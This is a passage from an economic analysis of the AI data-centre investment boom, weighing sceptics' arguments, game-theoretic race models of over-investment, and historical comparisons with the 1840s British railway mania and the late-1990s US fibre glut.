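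Spreading the revenue evenly makes the test too easy in one respect, because it allows for no return on the investment. In the first example, the builder receives $20 billion a year, half of what its customers earn, and after five years it has only recovered its $100 billion. To earn a 10% annual return, it would need about $26 billion a year, and its customers would need to earn about $53 billion instead of $40 billion.

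Goldman Sachs strategist Ben Snider later calculated that the companies would need more than $1 trillion of yearly profit to keep the returns their investors were used to while spending $500 billion a year on capex (Edwards, 2026, *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment*). Analysts expected a profit of $450 billion for 2026. Snider's standard is demanding, since the big technology companies had been unusually profitable. A company could fall well short of it and still make money on its data centres, although its shareholders would probably be disappointed.

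### The doubters at Goldman Sachs

Cahn thought AI would create a great deal of value but doubted that it would come in time for the people paying for the chips. *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a Goldman Sachs report from June 2024, included two contributors who doubted that AI would create that much value, alongside several of the bank's more hopeful analysts.

Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, expected the build-out to cost more than $1 trillion over the next several years, including power supply and applications. He asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He argued that the early internet had replaced expensive things with cheap ones, whereas AI would replace low-wage work with very costly machines. Amazon, for example, could undercut Barnes & Noble from the start because it had no shops to maintain. Covello's team had found that AI could update the historical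 data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

Covello disputed the usual reply that technology gets cheaper. He said chips had become cheaper because competitors forced Intel to cut prices, and Nvidia had no comparable competitor. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, had raised its prices over twenty years from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions in some cases. Kash Rangan, who covered software companies for the bank, pointed instead to servers. A Sun Microsystems server cost $64,000 in 1997, and within three years cheaper chips and free software could do the same work for a fiftieth of the price.

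Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated how much AI would add to the American economy over ten years. His calculation has few steps:

1. AI can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Automating them will be cost-effective within ten years for only 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. In those tasks AI saves 27% of labour costs, the average from two experiments.
4. Labour is only part of the cost of production, so productivity rises by 0.66% in total. Allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn lowers this to 0.53%.

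Acemoglu expected GDP to rise by about 0.9%, more than productivity, because automation would also draw in investment. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs used a similar method and estimated gains of 9.2% in productivity and 6.1% in GDP. Briggs expected AI to automate 25% of tasks eventually and counted gains from new kinds of work, which Acemoglu left out. These two differences explain over 80% of the gap between their productivity estimates. Acemoglu thought they disagreed more about timing than about what AI could ultimately do.

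The second and last inputs matter most. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision and applied it to AI in general, and the figure depends on how quickly costs fall. Excluding new tasks is reasonable in a ten-year forecast only if new uses take longer than that to appear. Acemoglu also left out a third experiment, in which programmers saved 56%, because the task was too simple. Including it would raise the average saving to 36%, which on its own would increase the result by only a third.

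Acemoglu's forecast gain of 0.9% is small for an economy, but in 2024 it would have been worth roughly $260 billion a year, compared with Covello's figure of about $1 trillion for the one-off cost. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the spending of 2024 and 2025 breaks even if the AI sector's output rises by about 1% of American GDP, while the spending of 2024 to 2027 needs a rise of about 5%. Acemoglu's forecast therefore comes close to supporting the early spending but falls far short of supporting the four-year total. The comparison is rough, because the model covers the companies' worldwide output, while Acemoglu was forecasting a gain to the whole American economy, most of which might never reach the companies. He had no firm view on how much of the investment would be wasted, but he expected some projects to fail and others to prepare the way for a better phase of the technology.

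Rangan also gave a much smaller figure for what the hyperscalers had spent so far, $60 billion to $80 billion beyond their normal cloud capex. Assuming Cahn's margin and a five-year life, they would need $24 billion to $32 billion a year from customers to recover it. This was still several times OpenAI's revenue, but a few successful products could close the gap. The much larger gaps depended on spending that the companies could still have cancelled.

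### Weak, late or lost to others

Sceptics argued that the technology was weak, that the revenue would come too late, and that it would go to someone else. People often treat these as one claim. Any of them would mean poor returns for the builders, but each needs different evidence, and events since 2024 have supported some more than others.

Covello argued most plainly that the technology was weak. In 2024 he said that AI often failed at basic summaries and that eighteen months of generative AI had produced no truly transformative application. He has since given up most of this. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast recorded in May, he said that the technology had made incredible progress and that consumers had adopted it much faster than he expected, so he had been wrong about them. Acemoglu, whose forecast runs to 2034, had thought AI would transform scientific research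 and product development only after that, if at all. By November 2026 Cahn (2026) was reporting in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that AI could design chips and do battery research at the level of a PhD.

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), Cahn wrote that progress in new models had tapered off just as companies were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres. He concluded that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, could justify building so much. At $44 billion a gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost $4.4 trillion, and with Cahn's margin customers would have to earn $8.8 trillion from it, which explains why he thought ordinary adoption would not be enough. But the slowdown did not last, and in July 2026 Cahn attributed the new surge in spending to AI agents that could work on long tasks.

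The claim that revenue will come too late has held up better. Eric Sheridan, one of the optimists in the 2024 report, gave a precedent that supports it. The Netscape browser appeared in the mid-1990s, but investment in that generation of the internet earned a positive return only in the late 2000s or early 2010s. A delay that long would outlast any accelerators companies bought in 2023, whatever their exact working life. At the end of 2025 Cahn, in *AI in 2026*, still put AI's revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year, against trillions of planned investment over five years. He predicted that many data centres would fall behind schedule in 2026 while adoption accelerated.

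Revenue has since grown fast enough to change part of Cahn's argument. In July 2026 he wrote that AI coding had made it clearer how data centres could earn their money back, and that people should stand in awe of Anthropic's growth, but he did not conclude that the spending was justified. On 30 November, with AI shares falling, he wrote that capital spending had reached unsustainable levels, although the fundamentals of AI had never been stronger. He also worried that if investors withdrew, AI start-ups might stop buying computing before their own revenue had time to grow. A software company short of money can lay off staff and wait, but most AI start-ups have few staff and spend nearly everything on GPUs.

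Even if AI proves powerful and develops quickly, the money it makes could go to someone else. In 2024 Cahn compared data centres with railways. The owner of the only track between two cities can charge a good price, but an hour on a GPU is much the same from any supplier, and new suppliers kept entering the market. In businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs, such as airlines, competition tends to push prices down towards the running costs. Covello expected competition to have a similar effect among companies that use AI. If one company cuts its costs with AI, its competitors can too, and the savings go to customers through lower prices.

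By 2026 this was Covello's main argument. He said chip companies had done well in earlier cycles when their customers did well, but were now prospering at the expense of every business that depended on them. In Goldman Sachs' *Will the corporate investment in AI pay off*, a summary of his 2026 report, he calls the situation "unprecedented and unsustainable", with most businesses yet to earn any return on their AI spending. His colleague George Lee, who is much more hopeful about AI, agreed that the existing profits AI companies could take from other industries would not repay the $7 trillion to $8 trillion he expected the build-out to cost. Lee thought AI would have to create new kinds of business, and that consumers might keep much of the benefit.

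Chip makers' profits are weaker evidence against the hyperscalers than they appear. A chip maker books its revenue when it delivers, while the buyer earns its revenue over the following years, so in any rapid build-out the supplier profits first. Covello now expects the balance to shift towards the hyperscalers. He prefers their shares to chip makers' because they would gain either if businesses began to profit from AI or if they slowed their own spending.

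Covello's record on timing is mixed. In 2024 he guessed that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become clearer within 12 to 18 months. In 2026 he called himself "as or more skeptical on the economics" and suggested that there might be a problem if people were still saying it was early in another two years. He also said that he had expected hyperscalers to cut capex if their shares lagged, but that they had raised it instead. He had come closer to what happened in his 2024 interview, when he said that the big companies had no choice but to keep spending while their competitors did, and that they would probably continue until profits or the economy weakened.

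## The race view: each firm chose sensibly and the total was too large

A third view of the build-out centres on Covello's remark that no big company could stop spending while its competitors continued. Each executive could be right that their own company risked more by building too little than too much, and the sceptics could still be right that the industry as a whole was building too much. Economists study such situations as contests, in which rivals spend money to win shares of the same prize.

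### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose n companies compete for a market worth V, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. If one company spends x and its rivals together spend R, then

profit = V × x / (x + R) − x

The company keeps spending until the revenue from one more dollar just covers that dollar, which happens where

V × R / (x + R)² = 1

If the companies are all alike, they all spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x and x + R = nx. Putting these into the condition gives

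x = V(n − 1) / n²

If five companies compete for a market worth 100, each spends 16, for a total of 80. Each wins a fifth of the market, worth 20, and makes a profit of 4.

The five would do better if they all spent 8, because each would still win 20 and make a profit of 12. But with the other four at 8, one company could raise its spending to about 25, take 43% of the market and make a profit of about 19, leaving the others with about 6 each. Every company has this incentive, which disappears only when they all spend 16. From there, a company that cut back to 8 on its own would see its profit fall from 4 to about 3.

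| Companies | Each spends | Total spending | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The market is worth 100 however much the companies spend, so nearly all of the 80 is waste for them as a group. They spend it because each company counts the revenue it takes from its rivals as a gain and ignores their loss.

Proportional shares also represent fairly mild competition. In a winner-take-most market, the biggest spender wins more than its proportional share. One way to model this is to raise each company's spending to a power r greater than 1 before working out the shares. This multiplies the spending in the table by r. With five companies and r = 1.25, each spends 20, and their combined spending equals the full value of the prize.

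### When capacity also creates value

A fixed prize describes computing poorly, because a new data centre can serve customers nobody served before. Suppose instead that each unit of capacity costs 1 and that total revenue is 10√X, where X is the industry's total spending. Revenue then grows as the companies build, but ever more slowly, because the price per unit falls. The companies again divide the revenue in proportion to their capacity.

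| | Total spending | Revenue | Industry profit | Net value to companies and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the companies jointly | 25 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Five rivals | 81 | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Best for companies and users together | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last column adds what users would have been willing to pay above the price they were charged. Competition makes the companies spend 81, more than three times the amount that would maximise their joint profit, and their profit falls from 25 to 9. But users gain so much from the lower price, as in the standard economic case for competition, that the companies are, if anything, building slightly too little for society. The spending is therefore over-investment when judged by the companies' joint return, but not when judged by the return to society.

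Rivalry produces too much investment for society as well only if something else goes wrong. Companies may win revenue without creating anything new, as when one chatbot takes users from an equally good one. Several may pay for nearly identical training runs. Or a failed bet may hurt lenders and suppliers who had no say in it.

### The Bank for International Settlements estimate

The most detailed contest model of the build-out is in *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In the model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. They invest about three times the efficient amount when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer new customers.

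The "efficient level" here means the level that is efficient for society as a whole. Rungcharoenkitkul measures the excess against the "social returns from the technology", although the paper's summary does not list what those returns include. The size of the excess depends heavily on how fully they include the gains to users. In the example above, 81 is 3.2 times the efficient level if only the companies' profits count, and 0.8 times if users' gains count in full.

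Firms overspend more when lower prices attract few new customers, because most of the revenue from a new data centre is then taken from rivals. In the example, a 1% price cut increases use by 2%, and the five rivals spend 3.2 times what would suit them jointly. If the same cut increased use by 5%, the multiple would be 2.5.

In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the race is more dangerous because companies rush to commit early and gain a head start. Uncertainty normally gives a company a reason to wait. Suppose a data centre costs 10 and will bring in either 16 or 6, with equal chances. Building now earns 1 on average. Waiting until the revenue is known, and building only if it is 16, earns 3 on average. But if rivals who built first would by then have taken half the revenue, a latecomer could expect only 8 or 3, neither of which covers the cost. The company therefore builds now and accepts an even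 chance of losing 4. If its rivals all do the same, they all lose money when demand is low.

Debt makes the losses worse. A company that has borrowed must repay its lenders whether or not the revenue arrives, and may have to sell equipment to do so. AI hardware is specialised, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies, which are short of money at the same time. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the losses from such fire sales grow with debt, and that trouble at one company can spread to others through their financial links.

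In the model, larger booms also end in deeper busts, and only a strong improvement in the technology's productivity can sustain a boom. Likewise, in the simple example, if revenue is half what everyone expected, companies that jointly spent 25 take in 25 and break even, while five rivals that spent a combined 81 take in 45 and lose 36.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) uses a different kind of model, in which a new technology spreads through a network and hype and reputation drive demand. Excessive investment amplifies booms and busts in that model too, so a link between the size of the boom and the depth of the bust does not prove that rivalry caused either.

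Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals, and describes the assumptions behind the 1.5 figure as conservative. The accounts show what companies spent, but nobody can observe what they would have spent without rivals. The 1.5 figure therefore depends as much on the model's assumptions about the contest as on the data, and it rises to three under a different assumption about demand.

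The model's account of debt fits 2026 better than the early period. The hyperscalers paid for most of their first AI data centres with their own cash. In January 2026, the BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) still expected the size of future investment to shift funding from cash flow to debt, and judged the risks to financial stability moderate. By October, Eren's *Building AI on credit* (2026) reported that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were funding a rising share of the investment.

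It is also unclear which years' spending was excessive. The five companies' capex for 2024 to 2026, including the 2026 forecast, comes to $1,362 billion. If that is 1.5 times the efficient amount, they should have spent about $908 billion, well above the $607 billion they spent in 2024 and 2025. If it is three times the efficient amount, $454 billion would have been enough, and they passed that figure during 2025. These calculations are rough, because capex includes spending unrelated to AI. Still, if the ratio is 1.5, the early data centres could have been worth building and the excess could have come from the later ones.

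### The bank's annual report

A few weeks before the working paper came out, the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* used an earlier version of the model to warn about the boom. It calculated the sector's "net economic surplus" if companies committed from about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion in AI capex between 2025 and 2030. In one scenario, AI delivers the full expected revenue. In the other, productivity falls by half and some of the financial arrangements between the companies fail.

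As competition pushes up capital spending, the surplus shrinks and can become negative in bad scenarios. The bank warned that disappointing returns could lead lenders to pull back suddenly and turn the boom into a long investment bust.

BIS defines "net economic surplus" as revenue minus capex and debt service. The name is a little misleading, because the measure leaves out any benefit to users beyond what they pay. A negative figure would mean that the sector had lost money, but users might have gained more than the sector lost. The report and the working paper use the same model, so the report is not independent support for the paper.

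The report adds that shortages of chips, electricity and grid equipment can themselves increase over-investment, because companies sign long contracts to secure future supplies and remain bound by them if demand disappoints. The executives who pointed to customers waiting for capacity in 2023 and 2024 were describing the conditions in which, on this account, companies are most likely to order too much.

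### The prisoner's dilemma version

A simpler and more popular account treats the build-out as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), a discussion paper from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, gives the following scores, with your score first in each pair and 4 the best.

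| | Competitor invests | Competitor does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| You invest | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| You do not invest | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If its competitor invests, a company scores 2 by investing and 1 by staying out. If the competitor stays out, the company scores 4 by investing and 3 by staying out. Investing is better either way, so both companies invest and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by staying out. Goswami argues that this explains how an executive can call the boom overheated and keep spending.

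Goswami's table favours spending heavily whatever rivals do, but in the contest model the right amount depends on how much they spend. When the four rivals in the first example spend 64 between them, the fifth firm should spend 16. If they raise their total to 72, it should cut back to about 13, because each share of the market now costs more to win. If they spend 100, it should drop out.

The two models also differ in how much a company loses by staying out. In the contest, a company that drops out gives up a profit of 4. In Goswami's table, a company that stays out while its competitor invests suffers a "catastrophic loss", with its platform becoming obsolete over five to ten years. The table's case for investing depends mostly on that assumption, which is close to what the executives told their shareholders. The scores also only rank the outcomes, so they can't show how large the excess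 is. Alphabet's spending of roughly $50 billion in 2024 and its planned $195 billion or more in 2026 would both count as investing.

Goswami calls the table an approximation for two reasons. A company that pulls ahead takes talent and scarce supplies, which changes its rivals' options in a way that doesn't happen to the prisoners in the original story. The reward for investing heavily also falls if extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements in AI models. Unlike the prisoners, the hyperscalers also make their choices repeatedly, and they publish their spending every quarter. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint without an agreement, but these companies have shown little sign of it and have kept raising their forecasts.

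### Will a few winners take most of the market?

The belief that a few companies will dominate makes the race seem worth such large sums. In October 2025 a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) called the contest to build the best AI "a winner-take-all game with strong network effects", and said this gave companies a reason to grow before revenue arrived. The annual report said only that the perception of such a market may be partly driving investment.

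The record of AI models so far gives little reason to expect one company to dominate for long. OpenAI had a large lead in revenue in 2024, but by mid-2026 Anthropic was selling more. Models that anyone can download and run have also stayed close behind the best. Goswami puts them within roughly six months of the frontier and argues that they limit what the leaders can charge. The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip also says open models catch up within months, but warns that this may not last, because the leading companies are trying to stop imitators from copying their models' capabilities.

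Dominance is more plausible in the software that businesses build around the models. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) describes a scenario in which customers find it so hard to switch that established companies stay dominant even when better alternatives appear. The paper compares this with Google's position in search and judges it the most likely of its scenarios. That outcome would give Microsoft, with its office software, more reason to race than a company that only rents out accelerators.

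Amazon, Microsoft and Google have shared most of the cloud computing market for years without any of them driving out the other two. The market is concentrated, but far from having a single winner. If it does become more concentrated, the race may not be the reason. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals after a bust like those of the railways. They would then owe their position to surviving the bust, which a company with plenty of cash might have done without building so much beforehand.

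The race view does not depend entirely on winner-take-most markets, since five companies competing for proportional shares would still spend a combined 80 to win 100. But without a few dominant positions to win, companies lose less by starting late and have less reason to commit early. If they wrongly expected the market to have few winners, the total may have been too large, but it is harder to say that each company chose sensibly.

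### Do users' gains make up for the excess?

Users gain from a race when extra capacity lowers prices or makes better services possible. Goswami reports that the cost of running models fell roughly 1,000-fold between 2022 and 2025, but attributes most of the fall to better algorithms, with smaller contributions from hardware and competition. Users would therefore have had much of the benefit with fewer data centres, unless the race also paid for the research behind those algorithms, as it probably did in part.

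Later inventors could benefit too, as they did from railways and telecoms cable. Kshirsagar and Chen doubt this will happen with chips, which age too quickly for new companies to build a business on the surplus. Land, buildings and power connections last longer, but are only about a third of the cost.

Defensive spending is the clearest case of a sensible private choice that may do little for anyone else. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes hyperscalers' capex as partly defensive, meant to keep business customers and partnerships with AI labs, and proposes a test for whether the spending pays:

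yearly AI revenue ≥ capex / useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

If a company spends 10 on AI to keep 15 of profit it would otherwise lose to a competitor, it is better off by 5. But it has no new AI revenue, so it fails the test. If the competitor's product was just as good, users have also gained little. No hyperscaler reports how much of its capex goes to protecting existing profit, so the benefits to users could outweigh the excess or fall well short of it.

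### Rivalry or high expectations?

Someone who sees only a company's spending can't tell whether it is building a lot because it fears its rivals or because it expects high demand. In the example with growing revenue, five rivals spend 81 when they expect revenue of 10√X. Five companies acting together would also spend 81 if they expected 18√X.

If AI has made rivalry fiercer since 2022, the companies raised capex partly because they feared competitors. In that case, they expected a smaller rise in productivity than the 2.7-fold rise that Wachter and Wachter inferred from capex.

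However, rivalry alone cannot explain how fast spending grew. The five companies' capex is on course to more than triple between 2024 and 2026, while the number of large rivals has hardly changed. In the simple contest, adding a fifth company to four raises total spending only from 75 to 80, and making the competition so fierce that no profit remains raises it to 100. Together these changes increase spending by a third. Most of the remaining growth has to come from a larger prize, meaning the companies came to expect much more revenue from AI. Chip shortages complicate the comparison because they held back some of the earlier spending.

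Companies' reactions to each other are ambiguous too. In early 2025 Alphabet and Amazon announced large spending increases within weeks of each other. In a contest for a fixed prize, a company facing an unexpected increase from its rivals would cut back, as in the example where it went from 16 to 13. Companies that raise their spending together may have had the same news about demand, may be treating a rival's plans as a sign that the prize is larger than they thought, or may be racing for a head start.

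Profits would be more informative than spending. Companies in a contest expect thin profits, but they do not plan to lose money. If the early data centres earned a little more than they cost, that would fit a race among companies that forecast demand correctly. Large losses would suggest that the forecasts were wrong, while high profits would suggest that rivalry had reduced returns less than the contest models imply.

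## The productive-bubble view: investors may lose while the public gains

People who hold the fourth view accept that the companies may have built too much and that their investors may lose heavily. They think the public could still benefit overall, because a railway or a cable keeps working after the company that built it fails.

Jeff Bezos, the founder and executive chair of Amazon, made this argument at a conference in Turin on 3 October 2025. He called AI "a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles" (Paoli, *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, 2025). He said a banking crisis like that of 2008 was simply bad, but after an industrial bubble "society benefits from those inventions" (*Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as ‘good’ kind of bubble*, a Financial Times report reprinted by Female Invest; Paoli has "investors" for "inventions", probably a mishearing). His examples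 were the fibre-optic cable that outlasted many of the companies that laid it, and the drugs from the 1990s biotech boom. By 2004 publicly traded biotech companies had accumulated net losses of more than $40 billion. Bezos also said that investors in such periods struggle to tell good ideas from bad ones, and that this was probably happening with AI.

In a November interview, reported in BBC News' *Google boss warns 'no company is going to be immune'*, Sundar Pichai compared AI with the internet. He said the internet had clearly attracted "a lot of excess investment" but nobody would now question that it was profound, and he expected the same of AI. He saw "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom and thought a collapse would hurt every company, including Alphabet. This is compatible with what he told shareholders in 2024 about the risk of building too little, which concerned only Alphabet's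 own risk.

Both men lead companies that are doing the spending, so the argument suits them. Harford (2025) joked in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that people had gone straight from denying an AI bubble to celebrating it.

### Why a bubble might be useful

The economist Carlota Perez set out this theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* in 2002, and *The Benefits of Bubbles*, a Stratechery essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, applies it to AI. In Perez's account, speculators first pay for infrastructure that a cautious investor would not have built, during what she calls the installation phase. After the bubble bursts, a deployment period follows in which the rest of the economy learns to use the infrastructure, at prices that no longer have to repay the original investors.

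Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as a development within the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, rather than the start of a new cycle. If the dot-com crash ended that revolution's speculative phase, her theory gives no particular reason to expect AI to need another bubble.

Harford gives a different reason why manias may help. A sober investor might never back a good idea, because rivals soon copy it and most of the benefit then goes to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

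The argument comes down to a sum:

society's gain = what investors get back + what users gain beyond the price they pay − the cost

If companies spend 100 and get back 60, and users gain 70, investors lose 40 but society gains 30. By Nordhaus's ratio, users would gain about 1,560 when investors got back 60, so almost any bubble would be worthwhile. But his estimate is for ideas, which are easy to copy, while a data centre is a physical asset whose owner can charge for every hour of use. In the earlier example of five rivals whose capacity creates new revenue, users' net gain only equalled what they paid. With that split, society breaks even if investors get back half their money and loses if they get back less.

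The sum also counts everything the investors built as a benefit of the bubble. Without a bubble, someone might still have built much of it a few years later, in which case the public gained only by having that part sooner.

### British railways in the 1840s

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, has studied the two booms that people most often compare with AI. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes how the British Railway Mania began with approvals from Parliament, which railway companies needed to force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction came later, and spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill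 and the Brontë sisters.

Britain's railways earned about £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on £60 million by 1850 or 1852, which would have been over a tenth of GDP. Hardly anyone asked whether total demand could grow that much, because investors and observers were concentrating on how to get the railways built. Promoters forecast a proposed line's revenue using "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods already moving by road and canal and scaled the numbers up. The method had predicted revenue very well in the 1830s but failed in the 1840s. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, quotes a story about a traffic taker who counted the sheep at a country fair and assumed that as many would travel every day of the year. He then doubled or trebled the number for "development", and found that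 sheep alone would earn the line 15%.

| | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1852 | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1856 | 8,707 | 22.0 | 2,527 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

In 1852, Britain's railways earned a quarter of the revenue investors had counted on. The new lines were used, but lightly, because too many had been built. Revenue per mile fell 27% between 1845 and 1848 and did not recover until 1856. By 1852 investors had put in £269 million altogether. That year's revenue was 5.6% of this, before the companies had paid for crews, coal or repairs, whereas investors had hoped for profits of 10%. Many approved lines were never built. Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847, but by 1852 the network had grown by only about 5,300 miles.

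Railway shareholders bore the losses. Charlotte Brontë's shares were originally priced at £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849. The companies kept building even as share prices fell, because they would earn a little from a finished line but nothing from an abandoned one.

Investors in Britain's railways were right about the technology but expected it to grow decades too soon. Enthusiasts had imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, but Britain reached 24,000 miles only in the early 1920s. Revenue also passed the hoped-for £60 million, reaching £109 million, or 6% of GDP, by 1905.

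The public gained a great deal from the railways, though perhaps less than it could have. Before the railways, the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine, even where the roads were good. But William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that funding the railways through a bubble left Britain with a very inefficiently designed network, which has caused problems ever since. Much of Europe, by contrast, planned its railways centrally.

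Britain also had railway manias in the 1830s and the 1860s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that the wildly speculative mania of the 1830s was profitable for investors, which encouraged the larger one of the 1840s. Odlyzko told Harford that the 1860s mania was a disaster for investors, and that it is debatable whether the public gained more than investors lost. The 1840s mania, the usual precedent for a productive bubble, is therefore only one of three different outcomes from British railway manias.

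### American fibre, 1996 to 2001

Internet traffic doubled every three or four months for a while in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that from early 1997 it was doubling only about once a year, but the telecoms industry kept using the earlier rate.

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a report that credited UUNet, a large internet carrier, with the estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Commerce officials repeated the figure in many speeches. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, traced it through another company's white paper to UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. *Words Matter* (2003), a post on the TaoSecurity blog, found a different citation for it, a phone interview with someone at the market-research firm J.D. Power. In a later message Odlyzko explained that UUNet's executives had mostly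 been talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only about their own network.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17-million-fold in six. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had grown this fast from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet in 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, still cited the rapid doubling as proof that fibre supply could not keep up with demand.

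Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements*, the potential capacity of America's long-distance fibre grew about 500-fold and demand about fourfold. The growth in demand was predictable from the figures for 1997. The internet then took up only 10% of long-distance capacity and was doubling every year. Private data lines took up 45% and were growing 40% a year, and telephone calls took up the other 45% and were growing 10%. Over four years, that gives

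0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

The case for the new networks depended almost entirely on the false claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, total demand would have grown nearly 2,500-fold, and a 500-fold expansion would have been too small.

Carriers laid only five times as many miles of fibre. The rest of the increase in capacity came from equipment that sends many colours of light down the same strand, which multiplied each strand's capacity by about 100. Better equipment on the old cable could have met actual demand many times over. By 2002 a single strand could carry 800 gigabits per second, while all the traffic on America's internet backbones averaged about 300.

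Nobody knew exactly how much fibre was dark, meaning that it had no equipment attached to light it. Carriers kept those figures private, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). Light use is not always wasteful. In *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way*, Odlyzko (2003) put normal use of internet backbones at 10% to 15% of capacity, partly because a fast-growing network has to add capacity in large steps. But normal light use cannot explain a gap between 500 and four.

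Odlyzko estimates that the long-distance networks cost on the order of $100 billion, or about 1% of one year's American GDP. The crash came in 2000, when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic (Coffman and Odlyzko, *Growth of the Internet*, 2001). Shareholders lost money, and so did lenders, because many carriers had borrowed to build. WorldCom, UUNet's owner, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. If internet traffic had kept doubling every year, demand would have caught up with the 500-fold capacity in about 2010. *The AI Bubble Question*, by the market-research firm Creative Strategies, also gives 2010 as the date by which the surplus fibre was in full use.

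Thompson argues that the internet became effectively free to use because bankruptcy had wiped out the cost of the fibre it ran on. The gain was probably smaller, judging by Odlyzko's figures. In about 2002, carrying all of America's backbone traffic cost around $2 billion a year, while the market for internet connections, excluding homes, was worth $15 billion. Most of the cost was in the local connections at the edges of the network, which the glut of long-distance fibre did not make cheaper. However, the glut had already lowered the prices on which the $2 billion figure is based.

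### How AI compares in scale

| Boom | Year | Investment as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7.3% |
| US telecoms | peak, late 1990s | about 1.5% |
| AI, five companies | 2024 | 0.8% |
| AI, five companies | 2025 | 1.2% |
| AI, five companies | 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% |
| AI, five companies | 2027 (estimate) | 3.4% |

The AI and telecoms figures come from Wachter and Wachter, who compare the five companies' worldwide capex with American GDP. AI spending was about half the telecoms peak at the end of the early period and passed it only in 2026. To match the railways of 1847, the companies would have to spend about $2.3 trillion in one year, three times the 2026 forecast. Railway spending also stayed high for longer. Its annual shares of GDP add up to 27% for 1845 to 1850, against 4.4% for AI from 2024 to 2026.

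### The recessions that followed

The BIS draws a more pessimistic lesson from much the same history in *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report. It lists the canals, the railways of the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify. Investment then fell, and the economy went into recession.

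The tally should also include the harm a recession does to people who may neither have owned the shares nor used the railway. It is hard to establish how much of that harm a bubble causes. British railway investment fell from 7.3% of GDP in 1847 to 1.8% in 1851, and 1848 was a year of depression. But the economy still depended heavily on the harvest, and most of the deaths in the Irish famine came in 1847. Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s. The American recession of 2001 was mild and lasted eight months. The depression after 1929 was catastrophic, but it had many causes besides electrification.

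If AI capex fell from 2.4% of American GDP to its 2022 level of 0.6%, the direct loss of spending would be 1.8% of GDP, minus the part spent on imported equipment. Falling share prices would also make households spend less. Quinn's reassurance also depends on who is lending, and the BIS notes that AI investment is growing faster than the companies' earnings and free cash flow, leading some to borrow.

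### Capacity in use and builders with profits

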